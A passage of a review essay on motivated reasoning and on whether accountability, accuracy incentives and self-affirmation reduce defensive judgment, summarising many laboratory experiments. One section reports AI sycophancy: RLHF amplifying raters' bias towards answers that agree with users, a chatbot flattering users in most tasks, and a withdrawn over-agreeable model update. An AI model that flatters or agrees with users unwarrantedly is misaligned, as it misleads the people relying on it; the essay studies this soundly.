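# Accountability, Accuracy Incentives and Self-Affirmation as Ways to Reduce Defensive Judgment

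## What defensive judgment is and why three interventions might reduce it

Defensive judgment means rejecting or discounting information because its conclusion is unwelcome, rather than because the evidence for it is weak. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly under the name of motivated reasoning. They have tried to reduce it by telling people that they may have to justify their judgments, by paying them for correct answers, and by having them write about a personal value before they see the threatening information. The subject has had practical importance since companies began training AI models on people's opinions of which answers are better. If someone judges an answer to be worse because it corrects them, the model is trained on that judgment.

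In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two prediction programs with the help of chatbots. Each program contained four planted errors. One error was overfitting, which means that a model has learned the quirks of its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. One participant, P23, did not believe the model was overfitting, since it had only six features (input variables). The chatbot corrected this directly, but P23 dismissed the correction, did not make the suggested repairs, and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because it had named overfitting as the problem.

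Bo and colleagues read the episode as confirmation bias. They may be right, but the episode alone cannot show that P23 judged defensively. The student had a plausible reason, since a model with few inputs generally has less room to overfit. P23 may only have started from a firm belief, or may also have wanted that belief to be right.

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

The terms for this difference come largely from Kunda's (1990) *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular one. Kunda argued that both goals affect which memories, rules and arguments people bring to a question. An accuracy goal favours those that seem most appropriate, and a directional goal favours those most likely to yield the desired conclusion. But people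 still look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they can't find one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. They don't realise that their search was biased, or that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats the desire to be right and the desire for a particular answer as separate quantities, so a person may feel both strongly. An intervention can therefore try to strengthen the first or weaken the second.

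Kunda describes a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and one concluding that it did not. Each group criticized the methods of the study that contradicted its view more harshly. The objections were reasonable ones (too small a sample, no random selection, missing controls), and defensive judgment is hard to spot because people apply such valid criticisms selectively. When participants had read only one study and had not yet seen a list of criticisms, both groups moved towards that study's conclusion.

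Even this result could occur without any wish being involved, because a supporter of capital punishment may find the contrary study less plausible given everything else they believe. Kunda tried to rule this out by having men and women read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risks as mild. Prior belief alone does not easily explain that pattern. More recently, Celniker and Ditto, whose 2024 study Hutmacher and colleagues review, asked people both whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They hid a fictitious study's results from some participants, so that those participants could not judge its method by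 its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias.

### When doubt is justified

Doubting unwelcome evidence is often simply correct. Suppose a person is 90% sure of a claim and reads a report that denies it, from a source that is right 70% of the time whether the claim is true or false. There are two ways in which such a report can come about:

- The claim is true and the source is wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
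- The claim is false and the source is right: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

The claim is true in about 79% of these cases (0.27 out of 0.34), so the person should now be about 79% sure of it. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, requires this confidence, though an onlooker might call it stubborn.

Now suppose the person decides, on reading the denial, that the source is right only 55% of the time. The two products become 0.405 and 0.055, and the person is still 88% sure, so the report has had almost no effect. The arithmetic is correct, but the 55% is a problem if the person arrived at it because of what the source said.

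A reader who is unsure how good a source is, however, can learn about it from a surprising claim. Suppose the source is equally likely to be good, and right 85% of the time, or poor, and right 55% of the time, which again averages 70%. Poor sources deny well-supported claims more often, so after the report the reader's estimate of this source's accuracy should fall to about 65%. But confidence in the claim should still be 79%, because the calculation already allowed for the chance that the source is poor. A reader who uses the lower figure to discount the same report again ends at 83%, having counted the original opinion twice. People can make that mistake simply because they are confused. In this example, a judgment can be defensive only if the reader marks the source down for its conclusion, but doing so does not prove that the reader's wishes influenced the judgment.

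Hutmacher and colleagues add that some researchers reject Bayes' rule as the standard. A starting belief of 90% deserves its weight only if the person formed it sensibly, and someone who reached it by trusting only agreeable sources will carry that error into later judgments. These researchers think the quality of evidence should not depend on the reader's opinions. The two standards differ over the role of prior beliefs, but under both, wanting a conclusion to be true is not a reason to believe it, and the definition of defensive judgment requires only that.

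### How the interventions are supposed to work

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments to someone else. According to Kunda, people already prepare a case for a dispassionate observer. That observer is imaginary and therefore easy to satisfy, whereas a real one may ask about the facts they left out. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises a theory in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock assumed that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. If people know their audience's views, they are therefore tempted to adopt them, but if they don't, they have a reason to look for objections before anyone else raises them.

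Paying for correct answers can change what people say without changing what they believe. Suppose someone privately thinks an unwelcome answer is 70% likely to be right, but the pleasure of giving the welcome one is worth 50 cents to them. If the correct answer wins a prize, the unwelcome answer earns 0.7 of the prize on average, and the welcome one earns 0.3 of the prize plus the 50 cents, so any prize above $1.25 should lead them to give the unwelcome answer. Here the prize only stops expressive responding, which is giving an answer one does not believe in order to support one's side. For a person who sincerely thinks the welcome answer more likely, the prize helps only if it also prompts them to re-examine the evidence. Even that may not be enough. Kunda warned that the wish to be accurate reduces bias only when people have a better way of reasoning, recognise it as better, and can call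 on it.

Self-affirmation, usually an exercise in writing about an important personal value, is meant to remove the threat that makes people defensive. It offers no reward for accuracy and need not mention the evidence. Claude Steele proposed the theory in 1988, and *Reconciling Self-Protection with Self-Improvement* (Sherman and Hartson, 2011) explains it in terms of self-integrity, a person's sense of being, in Steele's words, "adaptively and morally adequate". This sense draws on many sources, including roles, values, relationships and group memberships. A smoker can protect it by disputing a health warning or by quitting. According to the theory, a smoker who has just been thinking about being a good parent has less need to dispute the warning, and can take it as information about health instead of a judgment of their worth. *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection* (Alicke and Sedikides,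 2009) similarly argues that people with varied interests can partly offset a setback in one by turning to another. Affirmation should therefore do little when the information does not threaten a person's view of themselves. It is unclear whether a mistake about overfitting threatens a beginner in that way, and P23 might have needed a better explanation more than a boost to self-worth.

### Answers, beliefs and the weighing of evidence

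A study of any of these interventions can measure the answer a person gives, the belief the person holds, or how carefully the person weighed the evidence. One of these can change without the others, and a change in one is easy to mistake for a change in another.

In the study by Bo and colleagues that supplied the overfitting case, a count of correct answers would have missed a change in belief. Each student worked with two chatbots, one built to confirm the user's misconceptions and one that corrected them. Students judged 12 statements about the task before and after, and said how confident they were in each judgment. The number of correct judgments did not differ significantly between the chatbots, but when the researchers weighted the judgments by confidence, students did clearly better with the chatbot that corrected misconceptions.

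People can weigh evidence carefully and still be biased. In a 1989 experiment by Sherman and Kunda, people read a detailed study linking caffeine to the progress of a serious disease. Readers with a motive to disbelieve the study listed fewer strengths in its method and rated the method as less sound. Kunda reports that they still told the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones, so they had evidently read it closely. To show that an intervention makes people fairer, an experimenter has to show that they rate the same method equally whatever its result, not just that they read for longer or take fuller notes.

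### Preference raters, reward models and sycophancy

A preference rater compares AI answers to the same request and says which is better. The exact task varies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of such choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Chatbot Arena, users of an open website vote between two answers, usually from different models. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

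Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, r, such that the scores predict which answers people will prefer. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 0.41 gives 60%. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

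Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when that is not warranted. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues insist, a chatbot that agrees with a valid claim is behaving properly, so a count of agreements alone proves little. Still, the counts in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) are striking. A default chatbot agreed with the user's opening message in 26 of 30 tasks, disagreed in one, and flattered the user in 29. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was excessively sycophantic. The company blamed a new reward signal that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

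Training can amplify a small bias among raters. Suppose raters see a mixed pair, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, and they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score that answer 0.41 higher. In the idealised form of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, each unit of optimisation pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would agree 60% of the time after one unit and 88% after five. If raters instead chose the correction 60% of the time, the model would correct the user 88% of the time after five units. So an intervention that only moved raters from slightly favouring agreement to slightly favouring correction could matter a good deal, at least where the model starts out giving both answers fairly often. It would matter less where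 the model almost never gives the false answer to begin with, because training would have little to amplify.

Early evidence on how far real raters lean towards agreement is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that preferred answers were only modestly more validating, while Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that users rated a more accurate, less agreeable assistant as less respectful and less satisfying. Hiring more raters would not correct a bias that they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can push many raters in the same direction, in which case checking whether raters agree with one another will not remove the bias.

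## Laboratory experiments on accountability to an unknown audience

In a typical accountability experiment, the researcher tells some participants that they will soon have to justify their judgments to another person, and promises the others that their answers will stay anonymous. By the late 1980s, psychologists had run many such experiments, and the results appeared to conflict. Accountable people sometimes said whatever would please their audience, sometimes thought harder and made fewer errors, and sometimes became more stubborn. Philip Tetlock developed his social contingency model to predict when each would happen.

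### The social contingency model

Tetlock expected people to adopt an audience's views when they know what those views are, and to look for objections to their own views when they don't. He assumed that people like to make up their minds with as little effort as possible, and conforming takes the least effort. His model also covers people who have already taken a position.

A hiring committee member who will have to explain her vote to the director, but has no idea whom the director prefers, has a reason to ask what is wrong with her favourite and what a critic might say for the other candidates. This is pre-emptive self-criticism. But if she has already announced her choice, changing her mind or admitting doubts could make her look weak, so she will spend most of her effort finding reasons why she was right, which Tetlock calls defensive bolstering.

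Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, mention several older findings that fit the model. Negotiators who must justify a deal to the people they represent find it harder to compromise, probably because they know those people want them to be tough. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Psych Safety summarises a 1983 experiment by Tetlock in which people who expected to talk to a known liberal or conservative moved their stated views towards that person's, but did not think in a more complex way. People who did not know the other person's views kept their own and thought in a more complex way.

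People can combine the three responses. Someone facing an unknown audience may guess at its views and shift partway towards them, or may move to the middle of the scale, where nobody will disagree very strongly. Moving to the middle takes little thought, but an onlooker could easily mistake it for balanced judgment.

### Four policy issues and four audiences

To test the model's predictions together, Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, capital punishment and a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would have stopped making and deploying new nuclear weapons. Some participants had no audience. The researchers told them that their answers were confidential and that a team at another institution would analyse them. The others expected to justify their opinions to a fellow participant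 in a taped discussion. Some of this second group learned that the person was consistently liberal, some learned that the person was consistently conservative, and the rest learned nothing about the person's views.

The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Some participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts, and then rated each policy on seven-point scales (from unfair to fair, for example). Others rated the policies first and wrote afterwards. All the accountable participants knew about the discussion before they rated anything, so those who rated first had committed to positions by the time they wrote.

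Two scorers then rated the written thoughts for integrative complexity, on a scale from 1 to 7. The score depends on how many sides of a question a person recognises and how well they connect them, whatever conclusion they reach. On capital punishment, a participant who simply called it barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at certain crimes and the fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. Someone who explained why victims and criminals see the matter differently, and supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is certain, scored 5. Nobody scored 7. Where the scorers disagreed, the researchers used the score of the one who knew neither the hypotheses nor which group a text came from.

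The table shows the averages. A higher attitude score means more liberal views.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, attitudes first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, attitudes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote before rating the policies, an unknown audience raised complexity from 1.56 to 2.05, which was also significantly higher than with a liberal or conservative audience. The increase was significant on three of the four issues, with a similar but weaker trend on tuition. Among people who had already rated the policies, accountability lowered complexity, from 1.64 to 1.39 with an unknown audience, and complexity also fell with the liberal and conservative audiences.

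These differences are considerable, although they look small on a seven-point scale. If every text had scored either 1 (one-sided) or 3 (two-sided), the unknown audience would have raised the share of two-sided texts from 28% to about 53% among people who wrote first, and lowered it from 32% to about 20% among people who rated first. Nearly half the texts in the most self-critical group would still have been one-sided. The effect may also be hard to reproduce, since *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity* (Ploger, 2018) found no increase in complexity among 185 students.

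The researchers had expected that committing to a position would simplify people's thinking even without an audience, but it did not. Unaccountable participants scored 1.56 if they wrote their thoughts first and 1.64 if they rated the policies first. Commitment may still have affected what they wrote. Most participants leaned liberal, and the unaccountable ones listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue if they had already rated the policies, compared with 1.75 if they had not.

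### Conforming to a known audience

People who wrote first also moved towards an audience whose views they knew. Their average attitude rose from 4.80 to 5.49 for a liberal audience and fell to 4.37 for a conservative one. It was 4.68 for an unknown audience, so there is little sign that people moved to the scale's midpoint of 4, although movements in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

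People who rated first, without time to write about the issues, did not shift significantly. Tetlock and colleagues had thought that conformity might be automatic, but if it were, people should have conformed in either order. The shifts became smaller but did not disappear when the researchers adjusted for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed. People seem to have imagined how the other person saw the issue and been partly persuaded by that view. If so, extra time to think does not protect against conformity and may even encourage it.

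The experiment cannot show how long such a change lasts, because participants gave their ratings while they still expected the discussion. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and snap back once the audience has gone. He also said that people sometimes move without realising it.

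Accountable participants felt more nervous than the others (4.30 versus 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also had more fun (3.93 versus 3.15). Liberals who expected to meet a conservative were less self-critical than conservatives who expected to meet a liberal. Tetlock and colleagues attribute this to the mostly liberal views of the participants, not to a difference in how liberals and conservatives think.

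The complexity score is limited as a guide to defensive judgment because it rewards people for recognising a second side, whether or not that side has any merit. Someone who found good arguments both for and against the claim that the Earth is flat would outscore someone who simply rejected it. Capital punishment has no agreed answer to check conclusions against, so the experiment shows that people thought differently, but not that they judged better. The researchers also did not give participants any new evidence against their views. Experiments in which some answers are better than others are more useful for testing whether judgment improves.

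### Fewer errors about trials and strangers

Tetlock had already run several experiments of this kind, including one on first impressions in 1983. People who read the evidence in a criminal case tend to give too much weight to whatever they read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. When Tetlock had people read about a murder case, those who expected to justify their judgments did not show this effect, and they remembered more of the evidence. According to Psych Safety, this worked only if they learned of their accountability before seeing the evidence. The reason may be that the early evidence had already affected how people interpreted the rest. Someone who hears about the audience afterwards can reconsider the verdict only from memory.

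This experiment comes closest, among Tetlock's early ones, to testing how people treat disconfirming information, because the later evidence contradicted what readers had begun to believe. But the readers presumably did not care whether a fictional defendant was convicted. The experiment shows that accountability can weaken an early belief, which may be easier than weakening a belief that someone wants to keep.

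A 1985 experiment tested whether accountability reduces what Gilbert and Malone call the correspondence bias. This is the tendency to conclude that someone's behavior reflects their character or opinions, even when the situation explains it. In the usual test, participants read an essay defending a position and guess what its writer really thinks. If a teacher assigned the position, the essay reveals little about the writer's opinion, but readers still tend to assume that the writer believes what it says. Accountable readers made this mistake less, because they paid more attention to the pressures on the writer.

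Tetlock and Kim's (1987) *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* provides the most informative evidence about accuracy of these experiments. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and predicted how the same people had answered another 16. The researchers had the real answers, so they could count how many predictions were right and check whether participants were as accurate as they thought. For example, a person who feels 80% sure of each prediction but gets only 65% right is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

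Some participants expected to remain anonymous. Others were told, either before or after reading the test-takers' first 16 answers, that they would have to justify their predictions. Those told beforehand described the test-takers in more complex terms, predicted more accurately and had more realistic confidence than the other two groups. Late accountability therefore seems to fail even when people have not yet committed themselves publicly, since the participants told afterwards had not yet made their predictions.

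Tetlock later reported that the increase in complexity statistically accounted for the improvements in accuracy and confidence. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the experimenters randomly assigned accountability but could not do the same with complex thinking. People who took more trouble over the task may have both written more complex descriptions and made better predictions.

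Realistic confidence and accuracy do not always improve together. Ruscio (2000) asked 112 people to make clinical predictions, a task at which statistical formulas generally do better than people. Accountability made their confidence more realistic under some conditions, but it was unrelated to their accuracy. Someone who becomes less sure of a wrong answer is still wrong, but their confidence is more realistic and they may listen more readily to a correction.

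### Taking useless information seriously

Complex thinking can also make judgments worse. In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) gave 160 undergraduates two prediction tasks. In one, participants estimated the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read that Robert played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that his friends considered him honest, or that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Beforehand, at least 80% of a separate group of students had judged each of these additional facts useless for predicting grades.

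People usually make less extreme predictions when they are also given irrelevant facts, which psychologists call the dilution effect. For example, someone who predicts high grades for a student because the student studies 31 hours should not change that prediction after learning that the student is cheerful and plays tennis, but people usually do predict lower grades. Accountability made this effect stronger.

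Accountable people made more use of whatever they read, without getting better at telling which parts deserved attention. Tetlock and Boettger designed their study to test whether these people were merely avoiding extreme predictions because such predictions are harder to defend. If so, they should also have been more cautious when they received only useful facts. Instead, they responded more strongly to additional useful information, including reasons that made an extreme prediction more sensible.

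Participants may have trusted the experimenters not to give them pointless details. Tetlock and Boettger partly guarded against this by telling them that the information might or might not be useful, and that anyone who found it useless should predict an average of about 3.0. Some participants may still have felt that they ought to use the information, and expecting to discuss their reasons could have strengthened this feeling.

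Defensive people give too little weight to objections. Accountability can counter this, but it may also lead people to give bad objections too much weight. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites evidence of both effects. In a 1983 study by Kruglanski and Freund, accountability made people attend more seriously to evidence against their hypothesis. In a 2003 study by Barber and colleagues, it made people more susceptible to reasoning that sounded plausible but was wrong. So accountability should help most when the unwelcome information is sound, because some of the resistance it removes may be justified when the information is poor.

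### Grading one's own essay

*Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002) tested whether accountability also restrains self-enhancement, the tendency to judge oneself too favourably. The experiments on trials, strangers and students had not examined participants' opinions of themselves. In this study, students at the University of North Carolina wrote a one-page essay and then graded it for clarity, style, logic and other qualities. They had a motive to be generous, because good writing mattered to most of them and they were grading work they had just written.

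In the first experiment, 77 students wrote essays about whether the United States should explore Mars. Before grading their own essays, some learned that they would have to defend each grade to Chris Becker, a graduate student who had published widely and won awards for writing and teaching. The others expected to remain anonymous. The accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.31 on a nine-point scale, and the anonymous students gave themselves 6.82. The result is borderline (p = .05). If accountability had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about one in 20 experiments.

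In the first experiment, the accountable students expected a named, distinguished reader, while the anonymous students expected unnamed researchers. Sedikides and colleagues therefore told all 82 students in the second experiment that Chris Becker would see their essays and grades. They described Chris to half the students as distinguished and to the other half as a high-school student hoping to go to college. Students gave themselves lower grades when Chris was distinguished (8.25 against 8.93 on an 11-point scale), but accountability lowered self-grades with either reader, from 9.43 to 7.71 overall.

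That second effect is surprisingly large, given that the procedure had changed only slightly. Judging by the reported statistics, accountability lowered grades by about two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), compared with less than half of one in the first experiment. The effect went in the same direction in all four experiments, but its size varied too much to predict what accountability would do elsewhere.

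The third experiment, with 150 students, tested whether it matters that the audience knows who the student is. Students who had to justify their self-grades under their own names gave themselves 7.21. Those who had to justify them in writing but anonymously gave themselves 7.94, which did not differ significantly from the 8.27 that students gave themselves when they did not have to justify their grades. Sedikides and colleagues concluded that accountability lowers self-grades because people are identifiable.

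The groups differed in more than whether students were identifiable. When asked whether they would have to justify their grades, 40 of 45 identifiable students said yes, but only 28 of 49 anonymous students did. Anonymity may have worked partly by making students feel that they were not really accountable, though this is less likely because the groups' grades still differed after the researchers adjusted for these answers. The anonymous students also expected to justify their grades in writing rather than in conversation, which could have separately affected the grades.

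In the fourth experiment, with 115 students, Chris was either harshly judgmental and ready to examine every sentence, or relaxed and unwilling even to form an impression. Students who had to justify their grades to the judgmental Chris gave themselves an average of 6.37. The average was 7.78 for students who had to justify their grades to the relaxed Chris, and 8.08 for those who expected the judgmental Chris to read their work anonymously. So neither a harsh reader nor having to justify the grades was enough to lower them without the other.

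Sedikides and colleagues think that students who expect to be evaluated start to dwell on their weaknesses. Students with a judgmental reader said they were thinking more about their faults as writers (4.47 against 3.65 on a seven-point scale). But they were asked this after grading themselves, and giving oneself a low grade may itself bring one's faults to mind. When students were asked earlier whether they expected an evaluation at all, their answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of reader. After a further experiment, reported in *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?*, Sedikides and Herbst (2002) concluded that expecting evaluation lowers self-grades by drawing attention to one's weaknesses.

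The students may have changed their opinions of their essays, or they may have privately thought as highly of them as before and not wanted to seem boastful in front of Chris. Sedikides and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate these possibilities and suggest asking students again after a week or a month. The importance of being identifiable fits either explanation, but public modesty seems at least as natural a reading, since an anonymous person has no reputation to protect.

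Even if the students sincerely changed how they graded their own essays, their grades may not have become more accurate. The researchers compared the groups' grades with each other but not with an independent marker's, so it is unclear which group graded more accurately. If a fair marker would have given the essays in the third experiment an average of 8.5, the students who did not have to justify their grades came closest, with an average of 8.27. The experiments also do not show whether accountable students would take criticism better, because nobody criticised the essays. A student who gave herself a modest grade might still resent a teacher who gave her a lower one.

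### When accountability helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and the audience should:

- have views that they do not know;
- be interested in accuracy;
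- be reasonably well informed;
- have a legitimate reason to ask for their reasoning;
- care about how they reached their judgment more than about a particular outcome.

The strongest evidence is for timing, and it comes from the experiments on the murder case, personality predictions and policy issues. On the policy issues, accountability made people's thinking simpler once they had taken a position. The evidence for an unknown audience is also fairly direct, because Tetlock and colleagues compared it with liberal and conservative audiences in the same experiment.

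How much the audience needs to know is less certain. Students in the second essay experiment lowered their grades even when the audience was a high-school student, though they may have done so out of modesty. Lerner and Tetlock warn that people who suspect an illegitimate audience of trying to influence them may assert their views more vigorously or stop making an effort. A person who feels threatened by a correction might well regard the critic as illegitimate, and accountability to that critic could then make the person more defensive. The condition about process may also depend on the task, since Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen suggest that having to justify one's method may help only when a judgment requires weighing all the available information.

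Tetlock is cautious about applying these results. "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice," he told Beck, and he added that people need to respect the audience. An experimenter can choose one audience and conceal its opinions, but outside the laboratory people often answer to several audiences at once and have good reason to find out what each of them wants. Politicians, for instance, spend a good deal of time with pollsters to do this.

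## Laboratory experiments on self-affirmation

Self-affirmation does not depend on an audience. Participants write privately about something they value, and the experimenter usually presents this task as a separate study so that participants don't connect it with the unwelcome information.

### The writing exercise

In a typical experiment, participants rank about a dozen values and personal characteristics, such as creativity, sense of humour and relations with friends, by how much each matters to them. Half of them, chosen at random, then write for five to 15 minutes about the one they ranked first, explaining why it is important and describing a time when it mattered. The others write about a value near the bottom of their list, often the ninth, and explain why it might matter to someone else, such as the average student.

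Some researchers use a questionnaire about the value instead of the essay, and control tasks vary too. In one experiment, the control group listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours, because the researchers had noticed that students turn almost any writing about themselves into self-affirmation.

The list normally leaves out values connected with the threatening information. For a study of capital punishment, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, omitted religion and family values. A supporter of the death penalty might see herself as standing up for victims. Writing about justice could remind her how much her position matters to her and give her more reason to defend it, while writing about friendship may remind her that she would still be a good friend even if the death penalty did not deter anyone. Clayton Critcher, who has run several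 experiments on self-affirmation, reports that research supports keeping the affirmation outside the threatened domain.

### Evidence against a political belief

In their first experiment, Cohen and colleagues recruited 72 students who were strongly for or against capital punishment, and told them the study was about memory. After the writing task, each student read a fictitious four-page scientific report that contradicted their view. Supporters read that murder rates had risen in 12 of 14 states after the death penalty was introduced, and opponents read that they had fallen. Both versions described the same methods.

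Affirmed students responded more favourably on a combined measure of their attitude, their beliefs about deterrence and cost, and their opinion of the report's authors, by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, judging by the reported statistics. But their overall attitude to capital punishment did not change significantly more than that of the other students (1.74 points against 1.56 on a 13-point scale). This need not mean that they were still defensive, since someone can accept that executions do not deter murder and still support them as just punishment.

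Attitudes did change more in the second experiment, which used praise instead of writing. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students a test of "social perceptiveness" and told half of them, whatever their real score, that they had answered 22 of 25 questions correctly and were in the top 5%. On a seven-point scale, these students then moved an average of 1.93 points towards the position of a report that contradicted their view, compared with 1.25 points for students who received no score. About 62% of the praised students moved at least two points, compared with 40% of the others.

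The students sealed their answers in an envelope, so they had little reason to pretend to agree. However, praise from an experimenter may also put people in a good mood, and the researchers did not measure mood. The result was only just significant, so even if the true effect is as large as the one they found, an exact replication would have only about an even chance of reaching significance. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* notes that large replications have since suggested that self-affirmation may be "fragile" in some areas of psychology.

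The shift towards the report shows that affirmed people were less resistant to evidence that looked sound. It cannot count as a shift towards the truth, because supporters and opponents read opposite findings, both of them invented.

The third experiment examined how people treat evidence on both sides. Sixty-four students with strong views on abortion read a debate between a pro-choice and a pro-life advocate, did the writing task, and then rated each advocate on qualities such as reasonableness, knowledge, intelligence and bias. On a nine-point scale, unaffirmed students rated the advocate on their own side 6.17 and the opposing advocate 4.43. Affirmed students rated them 5.76 and 4.76, so the gap was 1.00 rather than 1.74.

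Only the lower rating of the students' own advocate was statistically significant. So affirmation mainly made people less generous to an ally, and there is little evidence that it made them fairer to an opponent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the bias had appeared mostly as praise because praising a persuasive ally takes less effort than criticising a persuasive opponent. The debate also made students more confident in their views, but the affirmed students' confidence rose less.

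### When affirmation makes people less flexible

Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007), in *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, found that the effect of self-affirmation depends on what people are trying to live up to at the time. They had 43 patriotic American students read a report arguing that US foreign policy had helped create the conditions for the September 11 attacks. Beforehand, some students answered questions about standing up for their beliefs, and others about being rational.

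In another experiment, 35 pro-choice students played Democratic legislators negotiating over an abortion bill with a research assistant who followed a script. The instructions warned that if the talks failed, a more conservative committee would probably write a stricter law. Some students first wrote down what they truly believed the law should be. In a third experiment, 39 pro-choice students only imagined the negotiation, after reading that good negotiators either stand up for what they believe in or make reasonable compromises.

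| Measure | What students had in mind | After affirmation | After recalling a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to the report (1–9) | Their convictions | 6.40 | 5.22 |
| Openness to the report (1–9) | Being rational | 5.70 | 5.96 |
| Concessions in the negotiation | Their true beliefs | 7.43 | 3.94 |
| Concessions in the negotiation | No reminder | 4.45 | 5.56 |
| Restrictions accepted in the imagined negotiation | Standing firm | 10.23 | 8.05 |
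| Restrictions accepted in the imagined negotiation | Compromise | 7.91 | 11.11 |

Affirmation increased openness when students were thinking about their convictions, although the effect was weak in the imagined negotiation (p = .10). It made no significant difference when they were thinking about being rational or had received no reminder of their beliefs. When the instructions praised compromise, affirmed students compromised less.

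The researchers' explanation is that affirmation frees people from whatever self-image the situation makes important. Someone who wants to see himself as a loyal partisan can then feel able to give way, and someone who wants to see herself as cooperative can feel able to refuse. Being rational is different because a person can accept or reject an argument and still feel rational. Affirmation had worked in the earlier experiments on capital punishment and abortion without any reminder of convictions. The researchers reply that partisans normally have their convictions in mind when reading about such issues. This is plausible, but they did not test it by including a group that received no instructions.

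The comparison groups are a more serious problem. Participants in these groups described a time when they had failed to live up to an important value, or had hurt someone or let someone down, rather than writing about an unimportant value. The differences in the table could therefore arise because affirmation made people more open, because recalling a failure made them less open, or both.

### Health warnings

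Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, returned to the caffeine warnings that Kunda had used to show defensive judgment. Sixty women, 28 of whom drank coffee, read an article that linked caffeine to fibrocystic disease and described the disease as a precursor of breast cancer. They then filled in a questionnaire about either their most or their least important value, and rated on nine-point scales how far they accepted the article's conclusions.

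Without affirmation, coffee drinkers accepted the conclusions much less than non-drinkers did (4.15 against 6.22), but with affirmation they accepted them more (7.23 against 5.81). Affirmed coffee drinkers also scored much higher than unaffirmed ones when asked whether they should and would cut down on caffeine (6.10 against 2.73).

If the non-drinkers were a fair standard, affirmation overcorrected the coffee drinkers' bias. They were about two points too sceptical without affirmation and about 1.4 points too accepting with it. The affirmed coffee drinkers believed the warning more readily than any other group. They may have had good reason to take it more seriously, because it concerned them, but the evidence did not establish it. After the experiment, Sherman and colleagues told the women that research on caffeine and breast cancer was inconclusive and contradictory.

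A second experiment measured behavior. Sixty-one sexually active students wrote for five minutes about a value and watched a 12-minute video in which six young people with AIDS described how they had become infected. The experimenter then paid each student an extra $3 and left them alone with some free brochures and a jar of condoms priced at ten cents each. Half of the affirmed students bought condoms, compared with a quarter of the others, and 78% took a brochure, compared with 54%. Affirmed students also rated their risk of HIV higher than they had before the study, while the others' estimates hardly changed.

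These purchases are stronger evidence than answers on a questionnaire, though only 23 students bought anything. Sherman and colleagues did not calculate each student's actual risk, so higher estimates were not necessarily more accurate. Condoms are a sensible precaution for many students in any case.

### Attention to threats and mistakes

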